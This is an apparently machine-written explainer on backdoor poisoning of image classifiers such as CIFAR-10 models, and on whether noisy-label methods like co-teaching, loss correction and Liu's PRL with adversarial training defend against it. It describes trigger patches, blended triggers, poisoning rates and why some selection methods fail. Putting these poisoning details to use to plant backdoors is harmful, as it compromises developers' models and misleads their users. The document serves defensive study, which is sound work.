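# Noisy-label learning methods as defences against backdoor poisoning

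## Backdoor poisoning and learning from noisy labels

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a particular mark, while the model handles ordinary inputs as its owner expects. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker does this by tampering only with the training data, and the tampered examples usually carry wrong labels. Wrong labels also arise from ordinary annotation mistakes, and researchers have worked for some three decades on ways to train models well despite them. More recently, several researchers have tried those methods against backdoors, mostly in image classification and sometimes in text.

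### Training on labelled examples

An image classifier is a function f with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given an image, it returns a probability for each class. In supervised training the developer supplies examples, each consisting of an image x and a label y, together with a loss ℓ(f(x), y): a number that is small when the model gives the label a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all N examples,

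L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

through a long series of gradient steps. For each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the batch's loss most steeply, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. No part of this procedure checks whether a label is true, so a wrong label moves the parameters just as a right one does.

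### A backdoor from data to deployment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated backdoors in neural networks, beginning with a classifier of handwritten digits. The paper focuses on outsourced training. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many users send the work to a cloud service or start from a network that someone else has trained. A dishonest supplier can then return a network that does very well on the user's validation images but misbehaves on inputs the supplier chooses.

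An attacker who can change only the data can do the same thing. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose the attacker wants certain images to be classified as "cat", the target class. The attacker picks 2,500 training images from other classes, a poisoning rate of 5%, pastes a small pattern, called the trigger, onto each, and changes their labels to "cat". The trigger in Liu's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks Under Data Corruption*, was a black-and-white checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, covering nine of an image's 1,024 pixels.

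A developer who downloads this set and trains on it in the usual way gets a model that predicts "cat" from ears, fur and whiskers, but also from the checkerboard. Learning the checkerboard lowers the loss on 2,500 examples whose labels don't match the rest of the image. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, write the training loss as a sum of two parts, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones, and ordinary training lowers both. The trained model labels a photograph of a truck correctly, but labels the same photograph "cat" when someone adds the checkerboard to the corner.

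Routine checks will not reveal the backdoor. Clean validation images do not contain the checkerboard that triggers it. If the developer takes the validation images from the poisoned set, a few will contain the checkerboard, but they will also be labelled "cat", so the model's answer will count as correct.

This is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned examples have the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, they keep their correct label. A trigger can also cover the whole image instead of just a patch. Liu also faintly blended fixed random noise t into the image x, making the poisoned image 0.9x + 0.1t.

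Backdoor attacks can succeed with very few poisoned images. Of six attacks that Li and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, four worked almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. The experiments in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) used only 100 poisoned images, a rate of 0.2%. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes, a small local trigger still succeeded nearly every time against a network trained with cross-entropy.

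### What the attacker and the defender can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only the training data. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), for instance, assumes that the attacker can modify the training set but not other components such as the training loss. The defender receives the resulting set and chooses which examples to train on, in what order, with what loss and for how long. Li and colleagues assume that the defender has full control of training but does not know in advance how many examples are poisoned or how they are distributed. The defender also does not know the trigger or the target class.

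The set may also contain no poison. A defence that always discards the most suspicious tenth of the data will then discard only good data, and Li and colleagues count this among the difficulties of the task.

Papers differ on whether the defender also has a trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be free of poison. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, assume ten clean images per class, or 100 in all for CIFAR-10. Two of the older defences in their comparison get 5% of the clean training data, about 2,500 images. Liu assumes none, reasoning that validation data normally come from the same suspect pool as the training data. Without clean images, the defender cannot tell which epoch produced the best model, so Liu reports the average over the last ten epochs instead of picking a favourable one.

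This threat model excludes the outsourced training that worried Gu and colleagues. A user who buys a finished network does not control its training, so a method that changes the training cannot help them.

### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, excluding inputs that truly belong to that class, since the model should assign them to it even with the trigger. Poison accuracy is the share of triggered test inputs that the model still assigns to their true class. A defender wants high clean accuracy, high poison accuracy and a low ASR.

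A model's ASR does not always determine its poison accuracy. The invented results below are for three models on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images of each class. The tester first scores all 10,000 images as they are, then adds the trigger to the 9,000 that do not show cats.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Triggered images called "cat" | Given their true class | Given another wrong class | ASR | Poison accuracy |
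|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no defence | 93% | 8,820 | 135 | 45 | 98% | 1.5% |
| B, first defence | 92% | 180 | 4,500 | 4,320 | 2% | 50% |
| C, second defence | 92% | 180 | 8,100 | 720 | 2% | 90% |

The two defences have equally low ASR, but the checkerboard trigger still makes model B misclassify almost half of the images it is applied to. That would largely satisfy an attacker who only wants a truck to be classified as something other than a truck. A low ASR therefore means that the attacker can no longer control which answer the model gives, but not that the trigger is harmless. Clean accuracy should be reported alongside both ASR and the error rate on triggered images, because a model that never answers "cat" has an ASR of zero when "cat" is the target class, yet misclassifies every cat.

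The count varies slightly between papers. Gao and colleagues leave out test images whose true class is the target class, whereas *Dynamics-Aware Loss* leaves out those that the model already puts in the target class without the trigger. For an accurate model, the two groups are nearly the same. A larger difference is that some papers report only one of the two measures. Liu's attack has several target classes at once, so there is no single class to count hits for, and the thesis reports poison accuracy. With the checkerboard on 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ordinary training there reached a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a poison accuracy of 2.1%, which shows that the backdoor worked.

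### Label noise and its remedies

Label noise means wrong labels in training data, whatever their cause. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, name online queries and crowdsourcing as two large sources. Benchmark datasets such as CIFAR-10 are nearly clean, so experimenters corrupt their labels on purpose, and most experimenters describe the corruption with a noise transition matrix Q. Entry Qᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i is labelled j. Each row therefore sums to one, and the diagonal entries give the probability that an example of each class is labelled correctly.

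With symmetric noise at rate ε and n classes, an example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − ε and receives each of the other labels with probability ε/(n − 1). At a rate of 50% on CIFAR-10, half of the cat pictures are still labelled "cat", and each of the nine other labels appears on about 5.6% of them. Because the errors are spread across nine classes, "cat" remains by far the most common label on cat pictures.

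Pair-flip noise sends all the errors of a class to one other class, so Q has 1 − ε on the diagonal and ε in the neighbouring column. Han and colleagues intend this to imitate fine-grained labelling, where annotators confuse only very similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier. The imitation is rough on CIFAR-10, where the neighbour is the next class in the list and some frogs are therefore labelled as horses. At a rate of 45%, 55% of the pictures in a class have the right label and 45% share the same wrong one. This ten-point margin is much thinner than under symmetric noise. Above 50%, the wrong label outnumbers the right one, and the data alone are not enough to tell which is true.

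In real data, the chance of a labelling error depends on the image as well as its class, so no single matrix describes it. Nearly every annotator will label a sharp portrait of a cat correctly, but some may label a blurred cat in the shade as a dog. Han and colleagues cite a model of such input-dependent noise from work on multiple annotators, but their experiments cover only symmetric and pair-flip noise.

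Wrong labels do damage because a large network has the capacity to fit them too, sooner or later, at the expense of its accuracy on new images. The remedies fall into four families:

- Selecting: the method trains only on examples whose labels look correct, which it usually judges by their loss.
- Relabelling: the method replaces a doubtful label, wholly or in part, with the model's own prediction. In the version called Bootstrap, the new label is a weighted average of the recorded label and the prediction.
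- Reweighting: every example stays in the training set, but suspect ones count for less in the loss, and some versions set the weights with the help of a small clean validation set.
- Correcting the loss: the method estimates the transition matrix and adjusts the model's predictions by it, or else uses a loss function that gives way less to examples the model finds hard to fit.

### Why researchers tried these methods on backdoors

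Noisy-label methods were attractive as backdoor defences because they appeared to tolerate heavy label corruption. When Han and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip noise, test accuracy was 49.50% with ordinary training and 72.62% with co-teaching, their selection method. At 50% symmetric noise, the figures were 48.87% and 74.02%. Drawing on such results, Liu stated that noisy-label algorithms can tolerate up to 45% wrong labels, whereas most backdoor defences, as far as Liu knew, could not cope with a high poisoning rate.

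Tolerance of label noise varied with the dataset and the method. On CIFAR-100 with 45% pair-flip noise, co-teaching reached 34.81% accuracy, less than three percentage points above the 31.99% from ordinary training. One loss-correction method fell to 6.61% in the pair-flip test on CIFAR-10, below the 10% expected from random guessing, because it lacked the good estimate of the transition matrix that it depends on. Han and colleagues also assumed the noise rate was known when they set how many examples to discard, but a defender against backdoors does not know the poisoning rate.

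Researchers tested the defences mostly at low poisoning rates. Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set in five of their six main attacks, and Li and colleagues used 10% to study how the loss on poisoned examples develops. But attackers also prefer low rates, since fewer poisoned examples are harder to find and poisoning a fraction of a percent of the data can be enough. Tolerating 45% poisoning is therefore useful mainly against an attacker who controls a large part of the data. However, Li and colleagues also report that their defence, which is not based on noisy-label methods, remained effective at a poisoning rate of 50%.

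Another, more direct reason to expect noisy-label methods to help against backdoors is that a dirty-label attack leaves images whose labels do not match their content. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes such attacks as naturally open to defences that check labels against images and correct mismatches. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with 100 poisoned images, the noise-robust loss from *Dynamics-Aware Loss* cut the local trigger's success rate from almost 100% to 0%. Generalised cross-entropy, another loss meant for noisy labels, left it at almost 100%, so a noise-robust loss does not necessarily stop a backdoor.

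Liu's procedure for poisoning data shows how close backdoor poisoning is to label noise. It first flips the labels of the chosen images, then adds the trigger to those images. Without the second step, the result is an ordinary noisy-label benchmark.

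## What kind of label noise a backdoor is

The amount of label noise a backdoor attack adds depends on which images one counts. In the CIFAR-10 attack from the previous section, 2,500 of the 50,000 training images carry a checkerboard and the label "cat". If the attacker drew them evenly from the nine other classes, about 278 came from each.

| Images counted | Number | Wrong labels | Noise rate |
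|---|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% |
| Any one source class, such as trucks | 5,000 | about 278 | 5.6% |
| Images with the label "cat" | 7,500 | 2,500 | 33% |
| Images with the checkerboard | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |

A dataset with 5% symmetric noise has the same overall rate, but the errors are spread evenly across classes. Each class loses 250 of its 5,000 labels and receives about 250 wrong ones from the other classes, so 5% of the labels are wrong whether one counts by true class or by recorded label. The images give no sign of which labels are wrong, whereas in the poisoned set a nine-pixel trigger appears in every mislabelled image and in no others.

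A count of the labels would show too many cats. "Cat" appears on 7,500 images and every other label on about 4,722, whereas CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size by design. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) considers such a count as a defence but rejects it, because the clean training data in its experiments were already heavily skewed towards some labels. A smaller attack also leaves a smaller surplus, such as 5,250 against about 4,972 with 250 poisoned images. Even a defender who correctly suspects the cat class still has to find the poisoned images in it.

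### Why correcting for noise rates leaves the backdoor in place

The noise transition matrix Q for this example records the fraction of each class that is relabelled, but not the trigger. The row for cats has 1 on the diagonal, because the attacker relabels no cats. Every other row has 0.944 on the diagonal, 0.056 in the cat column and zeros elsewhere. This noise is mild by the standards of the noisy-label literature, far below the 45% pair-flip noise that Han and colleagues used.

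Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, derive two ways of correcting the loss with such a matrix. Both assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class and that the image itself stays untouched. Forward correction passes the model's predictions through Q before computing the loss. If pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j, the loss for recorded label i becomes

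−log Σⱼ Qⱼᵢ pⱼ.

The model can then predict the true class, while the matrix accounts for label errors. Patrini and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy and similar losses, the corrected loss on noisy data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data if Q is invertible. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) still assumes class-dependent noise and a known matrix when it describes forward correction.

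Forward correction works well when the noise is the kind it assumes. Patrini and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes to a similar class, such as from truck to automobile. A 32-layer network then reached 53.6% test accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy. With forward correction, it reached 87.6% using the true transition matrix and 77.6% using an estimated one.

For a truck that carries the checkerboard and the label "cat", the same correction gives the label a probability of p_cat + 0.056(1 − p_cat). If the model assigns probability 1 to "truck", the corrected probability is 0.056 and the loss is 2.89. If it assigns probability 1 to "cat", the loss is zero. The correction therefore caps the loss at 2.89, whereas ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as p_cat approaches zero. But the loss is still lowest when the model predicts "cat", which is what the attacker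 wants.

On a truck without the checkerboard, the corrected loss is lowest, at 0.057, when the model predicts "truck". The model can minimise the loss on trucks both with and without the checkerboard, because it can use the checkerboard to distinguish them. Over the whole training set, a model that predicts "cat" whenever the trigger is present and the true class otherwise has an average corrected loss of 0.049. A model that always predicts the true class has an average of 0.193, so training favours the backdoor.

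Backward correction fails for a related reason. It multiplies the vector of an image's losses under each possible label by the inverse of Q. In the example, a truck labelled "truck" gets 1.059 times its ordinary loss minus 0.059 times the loss it would have had as a "cat". An image labelled "cat" keeps its ordinary loss. The amounts subtracted for correctly labelled trucks cancel the cat losses on the mislabelled ones if the model treats both groups alike, but a backdoored model gives "cat" a high probability on the triggered trucks and a low one on the rest. The poisoned images therefore pull the model towards "cat" as strongly as they did without correction.

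The defender would also have to find Q. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they then find an image that this network assigns to the class with very high confidence, and use its predicted probabilities for that image as a row of the matrix. Their proof requires the network to model the probabilities of the noisy labels accurately. With a backdoor, this accuracy makes the estimate fail, because a network that has learned the trigger assigns almost no probability to the label "cat" for a truck without the trigger. The estimated matrix is therefore close to the identity matrix and corrects almost nothing.

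A defender who knew the trigger could use two matrices, the identity for images without the trigger and a matrix with a 1 in the cat column of every row for images with it. The second matrix has no inverse, and under forward correction it makes the loss zero whatever the model predicts. The ideal correction amounts to leaving the triggered images out of training, so the defender must find them first. Against dirty-label attacks, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* recommends checks on single examples instead of class rates, including clustering the model's internal representations and comparing an image with its nearest neighbours.

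### Liu's reduction

Liu's thesis focuses on the images. The corrections above fail because the model can distinguish a truck with the trigger from an ordinary one. If training made the model insensitive to the trigger, a triggered truck labelled "cat" would be just another mislabelled truck, which a noisy-label algorithm could handle.

Liu writes a poisoned image as x + t, where x is the original and t the trigger, and makes two assumptions about the attack:

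- Bounded corruption: the attacker alters at most a share ε of the training examples. In addition, for each class c, the number of examples that wrongly carry the label c is at most ε times the number that truly belong to c. Liu sets the upper limit of ε at 0.5.
- Small trigger: the size of t, measured by some norm, is at most τ, and adding t does not change what the image shows.

Liu also takes for granted that some algorithm exists that can cope with a share ε of wrong labels when the images are clean.

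The defender wants a model f with a low loss ℓ(f(x + t), y) on triggered images with their true labels y, but does not know t. Liu therefore replaces it with the most harmful perturbation c of the permitted size:

minimise over f the maximum over ‖c‖ ≤ τ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ + c), yᵢ).

The trigger is one of the permitted perturbations, so the loss under the worst perturbation is at least as high as the loss under the trigger. Training against worst-case perturbations, called adversarial training, usually computes a separate perturbation for each image, but in Liu's formula the same perturbation c is applied to all the images, as a trigger is.

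This objective still requires clean images and true labels. Liu assumes that changing an image by s changes the loss by at most K·s, where K is the Lipschitz constant. Replacing the clean images with the poisoned set then adds at most ετK to the bound, because only a share ε of the images differ, each by at most τ. To handle the labels, Liu uses an existing noisy-label algorithm.

The thesis tries three of them. Self-paced learning (SPL) keeps the examples with the smallest loss in each batch, as co-teaching does. Provable robust learning (PRL) keeps those with the smallest gradient at the loss layer. For cross-entropy, the size of this gradient is the length of f(x) − y, where y is a vector with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. Bootstrap, the relabelling method, keeps every example.

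SPL and PRL often agree, but PRL also takes account of how concentrated the model's probability is on another class. Suppose the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1 on two CIFAR-10 images. It puts the remaining 0.9 on a single class for the first image and spreads it evenly over the other nine classes for the second. The loss is 2.30 for both, but the gradient has length 1.27 for the first image and 0.95 for the second, so PRL discards the first sooner.

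With SPL or PRL, the combined algorithm does the following for each batch of m examples:

1. It keeps the (1 − ε)m examples that the noisy-label algorithm trusts most.
2. For each of these, it works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It averages these directions over the examples, multiplies the average by τ and clips the result so that pixel values stay valid. This gives the perturbation c.
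3. It adds c to the images and again selects (1 − ε)m examples, now judging them by their loss or gradient after the perturbation.
4. It takes one gradient step on the selected examples.

The selection in the first step matters because wrong labels would spoil the perturbation. For a truck image that contains the trigger and is labelled "cat", raising the loss means making the model less likely to classify the image as a cat. The perturbation would then weaken the trigger instead of imitating it.

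### What the theorem guarantees

Liu's Theorem 6 bounds the loss on triggered images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_t ≤ R_c + K(2τ + ετ) + Γ.

R_t is the expected loss on new images with the trigger, judged against their true labels. R_c is the average loss on the training images in their poisoned form, with c added, and again judged against their true labels. The term 2τK allows for the difference between the real trigger and c: each has size at most τ, so they lie at most 2τ apart. The term ετK allows for the share of training images that already contain the trigger. The last term covers the gap between training images and new ones:

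Γ = √{[¼k log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)) + ¼ + log(n/δ) + 2 log(6n + 3k)] / (n − 1)}.

Here n is the number of training examples, w is the vector of the network's k parameters, and σ is the spread the proof assumes for those parameters before training.

The term R_c is the main difficulty because it contains the true labels, which the defender lacks. The theorem does not show that a noisy-label algorithm makes R_c small. For PRL, Liu adds a proposition that R_c is of order ε, but it requires a further condition on the shape of the loss. Liu writes that R_c is hard to analyse for a deep network without such a condition, and the thesis otherwise treats the noisy-label algorithms as black boxes.

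K is also a problem, because a working backdoor makes it large. Suppose a trigger of size 0.05 lowers the probability of the true class from 0.98 to 0.01. The loss rises from 0.02 to 4.6, so K is at least 92, and the 2τK term alone is 9.2. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The bound becomes informative only if training has already made the model insensitive to small input changes, and Liu relies on adversarial training to do this. Γ can also be large. It exceeds 1.3 when the model has ten times as many parameters as training images and the parameters are of typical size σ.

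The theorem gives a reason to combine the two techniques, since one works on the labels and the other on K, but it is not a practical guarantee for a deep network.

### Crowded target classes, large triggers and varying triggers

The worked example reaches the limit on corruption in each class at an overall poisoning rate of only 5%. It has 2,500 false cats and 5,000 true ones, a ratio of exactly 0.5. With n equal classes and a single target class, the highest poisoning rate the assumption permits is 1/(2n). On CIFAR-100 that is 0.5%, or 250 images. An attacker who poisoned 45% of CIFAR-10 with "cat" as the only target label would produce 22,500 false cats, a ratio of 4.5.

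Liu's experiments use poisoning rates of up to 45%, but their attack has several target classes. If the wrong labels spread evenly over the ten classes, each class gains 2,250 of them at the 45% rate and the ratio is 0.45, just inside the limit. An even spread also makes the labels look more like ordinary noise than in the worked example. At a poisoning rate of 15%, it leaves 15% wrong labels among the images labelled "cat", compared with 60% for a single-target attack.

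The small-trigger assumption fits some attacks much better than others. Liu tests the checkerboard patch and the blended pattern, and sets τ, the limit on the change to any pixel value, to 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a black or white square of the checkerboard changes a mid-grey pixel by 0.5, ten times the limit. The patch changes only nine pixels, but the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the theorem does not cover the patch attack at this τ.

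Liu's blended trigger comes much closer. Mixing in a noise pattern at a weight of 0.1 changes a pixel value by at most 0.1, and usually by less, if the pattern stays within the valid range. The standard version of the blended attack is stronger, with a weight of 0.2 according to *Perturb and Recover* (2024). That paper also introduces a trigger of coloured stripes with a weight of only 0.03, which would meet Liu's limit at every pixel.

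An experiment in *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (2022) indicates how well small perturbations can imitate a trigger. The researchers searched for harmful perturbations in a 2-by-2-pixel square in the bottom right corner of the image, and raised the permitted change per pixel from 2/255 to 64/255. A patch backdoor responded gradually as the limit rose. Liu's τ is about 13/255, towards the lower end of that range, so a perturbation of that size probably imitates a strong patch only in part. A blended backdoor hardly responded, as expected when the search is confined to one corner. This result is therefore weak evidence about Liu's method, where c covers the whole image.

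Some attacks compute a different trigger for each image. Liu considers only fixed triggers and leaves these attacks for future work. If every per-image trigger stayed within τ, the distance argument behind the 2τK term would still hold for each image. The training objective would have to change, however, because the worst shared perturbation may be less harmful than triggers tailored to each image. Step 2 would have to compute a separate c for each image, as ordinary adversarial training does.

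### What happened on CIFAR-10

Liu trained 32-layer networks with ordinary training, with each noisy-label method alone, with adversarial training alone, and with the combinations. The table gives poison accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Patch, 15% poisoned | Patch, 45% | Blended, 15% | Blended, 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Bootstrap | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
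| SPL | 34.6% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| PRL | 81.7% | 17.5% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial training only | 66.6% | 51.3% | 65.2% | 34.7% |
| Bootstrap with adversarial training | 3.1% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 6.1% |
| SPL with adversarial training | 77.6% | 14.0% | 74.8% | 35.1% |
| PRL with adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.9% | 79.7% | 49.9% |

At 15%, PRL kept 81.7% of the patched images in their true class but only 6.4% of the blended ones. Liu flips the labels by the same procedure in both attacks, so the label noise is of the same kind and amount. These two properties therefore cannot predict whether a noisy-label method will stop a backdoor, because the trigger matters as well. Label noise can also be harmful when the images are untouched, since an attack called FLIP installs a backdoor by changing labels alone.

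PRL's success against the patch was also fragile. At a poisoning rate of 25%, its poison accuracy fell to 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.2 points across runs.

Adding adversarial training made the largest difference on the blended attack, where the trigger is nearly as small as the theory requires. On the patch attack, it slightly lowered PRL's result at 15% but raised its poison accuracy from 45.9% to 78.1% at 25%. The patch violates the small-trigger assumption, so the theorem cannot explain that gain. Adding adversarial training did not reliably improve the other methods either. SPL hardly improved on the patch at 45%, and Bootstrap stayed close to ordinary training on the patch at both rates.

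Adversarial training alone provides much of the protection. At 15%, PRL added 14 to 15 percentage points to it. At 45% on the patch, PRL added less than eight points, and the combination's standard deviation was 12.5. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, however, adversarial training alone reached a poison accuracy of only 0.3% against a patch on 15% of the images, compared with 98.0% for PRL alone.

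PRL with adversarial training lost a moderate amount of clean accuracy at low poisoning rates and a large amount at high ones. With 15% patch poisoning, accuracy on clean test images was 85.4% for ordinary training, 80.3% for PRL with adversarial training and 66.8% for adversarial training alone. Adding PRL thus recovered most of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, and the combined model was almost as accurate with the trigger (80.2%) as without it. With 45% blended poisoning, clean accuracy was 84.1% for ordinary training, 57.2% for PRL with adversarial training and 38.0% for adversarial training alone.

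Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, except for Bootstrap's. Against patches on 15% of the images, adversarial training raised PRL's poison accuracy from 15.2% to 47.1% and lowered its clean accuracy from 52.4% to 47.2%. It also raised Bootstrap's poison accuracy from 5.2% to 44.7%, whereas on CIFAR-10 Bootstrap had failed against the patch even with adversarial training.

Liu also ran two defences designed for backdoors. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive, and the version in the thesis uses 5% of the clean training data. Spectral signatures filters out examples whose internal representations stand out along one direction. PRL with adversarial training had a higher poison accuracy than either defence in all four settings of the table. The gap was smallest for the blended attack at 45%, where PRL reached 49.9% and spectral signatures 41.3%. However, Liu notes that fine-pruning was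 meant for attacks with a single target class, so it is at a disadvantage against an attack with several.

### Knowing the poisoning rate, and other complications

The algorithm uses ε to decide how many examples to discard, but a real defender does not know the poisoning rate. Liu therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ε fixed at 0.5, so the algorithm always discarded half of each batch. With 15% patch poisoning, the poison accuracy of PRL with adversarial training fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.1%. With 45% patch poisoning, ε was close to the true rate, yet poison accuracy fell from 58.9% in the main experiment to 27.0%. With 45% blended poisoning, poison accuracy was 54.2%, slightly above the main result.

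Another experiment used PRL in only one of the two places where the algorithm selects examples. Poison accuracy against the 15% patch was 80.8% with selection only while computing the perturbation, and 2.8% with selection only while updating the model. Liu concludes that clean labels matter more for the perturbation. That fits the danger that a perturbation may hide the trigger, but the 2.8% is hard to explain, since PRL without any perturbation reached 81.7% and adversarial training without any selection reached 66.6%. At 45%, selecting only for the perturbation gave 67.9%, better than selecting in both places. These results suggest that the combination does not work simply by turning a backdoor into label noise and then filtering out the wrong labels.

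Liu also tried using no labels to train most of the network, the part that turns an image into an internal representation. This part can be handled separately because the sensitivity of the whole model is at most the product of the sensitivities of its parts. Liu trained it with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to two randomly altered versions of the same image. Liu then trained only the last layer with PRL and limited that layer's largest singular value to keep it from magnifying small differences. The training data were 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, some poisoned, and a further set of clean unlabelled images.

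With unlabelled images from CIFAR-100, this version reached a poison accuracy of 83.0% against the patch at 15%, compared with 64.4% for PRL with adversarial training on the same labelled data. Against the blended attack at 45%, it reached 71.5%, compared with 35.6% for adversarial training. Adversarial training did better against the patch at 45%, reaching 46.5% compared with 32.9% for the label-free representation. The limit on the last layer was essential in some settings. Against the patch at 25%, removing it reduced poison accuracy from 80.8% to 26.9%.

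## Small-loss selection and co-teaching on backdoored data

SPL and co-teaching both use small-loss selection, which means they train a model only on the examples with the lowest current loss. This relies on low-loss examples having correct labels. They usually do early in training when the label noise is ordinary, but they may not when the data contains a backdoor.

### Why a wrong label usually has a high loss

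Under 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, half the trucks are labelled "truck" and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine labels. A network that recognises trucks but cannot yet tell one from another minimises its average loss by matching these proportions, giving "truck" a probability of 50% and each other label about 5.6%. Its loss is then 0.69 on a truck labelled "truck" and 2.89 on a truck with any other label. To lower the loss on the wrong labels, the network has to memorise individual photographs, which takes longer than learning what trucks look like.

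The gap is much smaller under pair-flip noise. At a rate of 45%, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.60 for the right label and 0.80 for the wrong one.

Experiments support this order of learning. When Han and colleagues trained a network normally on MNIST with noisy labels, its test accuracy first rose very high, then gradually fell as the network memorised the errors. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, tracked clean and corrupted examples separately on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. Early in training, the network's predictions matched the recorded labels more often on the clean examples than on the corrupted ones.

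### How co-teaching works

Co-teaching trains two networks, A and B, with the same architecture but different random starting values. For each batch of images:

1. Both networks compute the loss on every image.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Network A takes a gradient step on B's selection, and network B takes one on A's.

The share R falls during training according to

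R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/Tₖ, 1),

where T is the number of epochs so far, τ is the final share of images to drop and Tₖ is the number of epochs over which the dropping rate rises. Han and colleagues set τ to the true noise rate and Tₖ to 10. At a noise rate of 45% and a batch size of 128, each network therefore uses the whole batch at the start, about 99 images after five epochs and about 70 from the tenth epoch on. The schedule starts gently because an untrained network's losses say little about the labels, and because the method assumes that a network will not memorise wrong labels in the first few epochs.

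Dropping a somewhat larger fraction of the examples than the noise rate worked better than matching it. On MNIST with 45% pair-flip noise, accuracy was 87.63% when the dropped fraction, τ, equalled the noise rate and 97.89% when τ was 1.25 times the noise rate. At 1.5 times, accuracy fell to 69.47%, probably because too few images remained.

The exchange in step 3 limits how much a network reinforces its own mistakes. Suppose 100 training images have wrong labels and network A has by chance begun to fit 20 of them. If A selected its own training images, it would keep selecting those 20 and fit them more closely. If network B has begun to fit an independent random 20, the two sets share only about four images. A then trains on B's 20 mistakes but reinforces only about four of its own. Han and colleagues compare this to students who check each other's exam papers because they overlook errors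 in their own.

The results are consistent with this explanation. The version of MentorNet that Han and colleagues tested selects small-loss examples with a single network. On CIFAR-10, it was 14.5 percentage points less accurate than co-teaching with 45% pair-flip noise, and about three points less accurate with 50% symmetric noise.

### Why a shared trigger can defeat the selection

A network that had learned the ordinary classes but not the trigger would have a much higher loss on poisoned images than on clean ones. With 5.6% of the trucks labelled "cat", as in the example with 2,500 poisoned images, its loss would be 0.06 on a correctly labelled truck and 2.89 on a poisoned one, a wider gap than under 50% symmetric noise. But the gap closes once the network learns the trigger, so small-loss selection works only if the network learns the ordinary classes first.

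A simplified example shows why a network may learn the trigger early. Suppose one weight connects the checkerboard to the score for "cat", and each image containing the checkerboard moves this weight by one unit. All 2,500 poisoned images have the same label, so together they raise the weight by 2,500 units. Clean images don't contain the checkerboard, so they don't move it. If 2,500 images with random wrong labels each moved a weight up or down by one unit with equal probability, most of the movements would cancel, and the net change would typically be about 50 units, the square root of 2,500. The weights of a real network depend on one another, so the example doesn't predict how many epochs the network will take to learn the trigger. It does explain why errors that follow one rule can be easier to learn than the same number of random errors.

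Suppose a batch of 200 images contains 10 poisoned ones, and the network already fits the trigger, so the poisoned images have low losses. If the defender correctly guesses a poisoning rate of 5% and drops the 10 images with the highest losses, all 10 are clean. The poisoned share of the batch rises from 5.0% to 5.3%. Dropping half the batch, as Liu did when treating the poisoning rate as unknown, would raise it to 10%. The clean images removed are also the difficult ones, such as a truck seen from an odd angle, which would improve the network most.

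Co-teaching makes this worse because it raises the drop rate gradually. With τ at 5%, each network drops no images from the batch at first, 5 after five epochs and 10 after ten. During those epochs it trains on nearly all the poisoned images. This schedule is harmless for random errors, which a network takes a long time to memorise, but it may give the network enough time to learn a trigger.

A second network does not help if both networks learn the same trigger. Exchanging small-loss examples works because different random starting values lead the networks to make different mistakes, but both networks train on data that contains the trigger. If both fit all 100 poisoned images in a set, each selects all 100 for the other.

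More recent measurements support the claim that networks fit poisoned images quickly. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) measured the entropy of a network's predicted probabilities, −Σ p log p, for each CIFAR-10 image during training, with a blended trigger as the attack. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and largest when it is spread evenly across classes. It fell faster for poisoned images than for clean ones. The difference shrank towards the end of training because entropy had become low for most clean images too.

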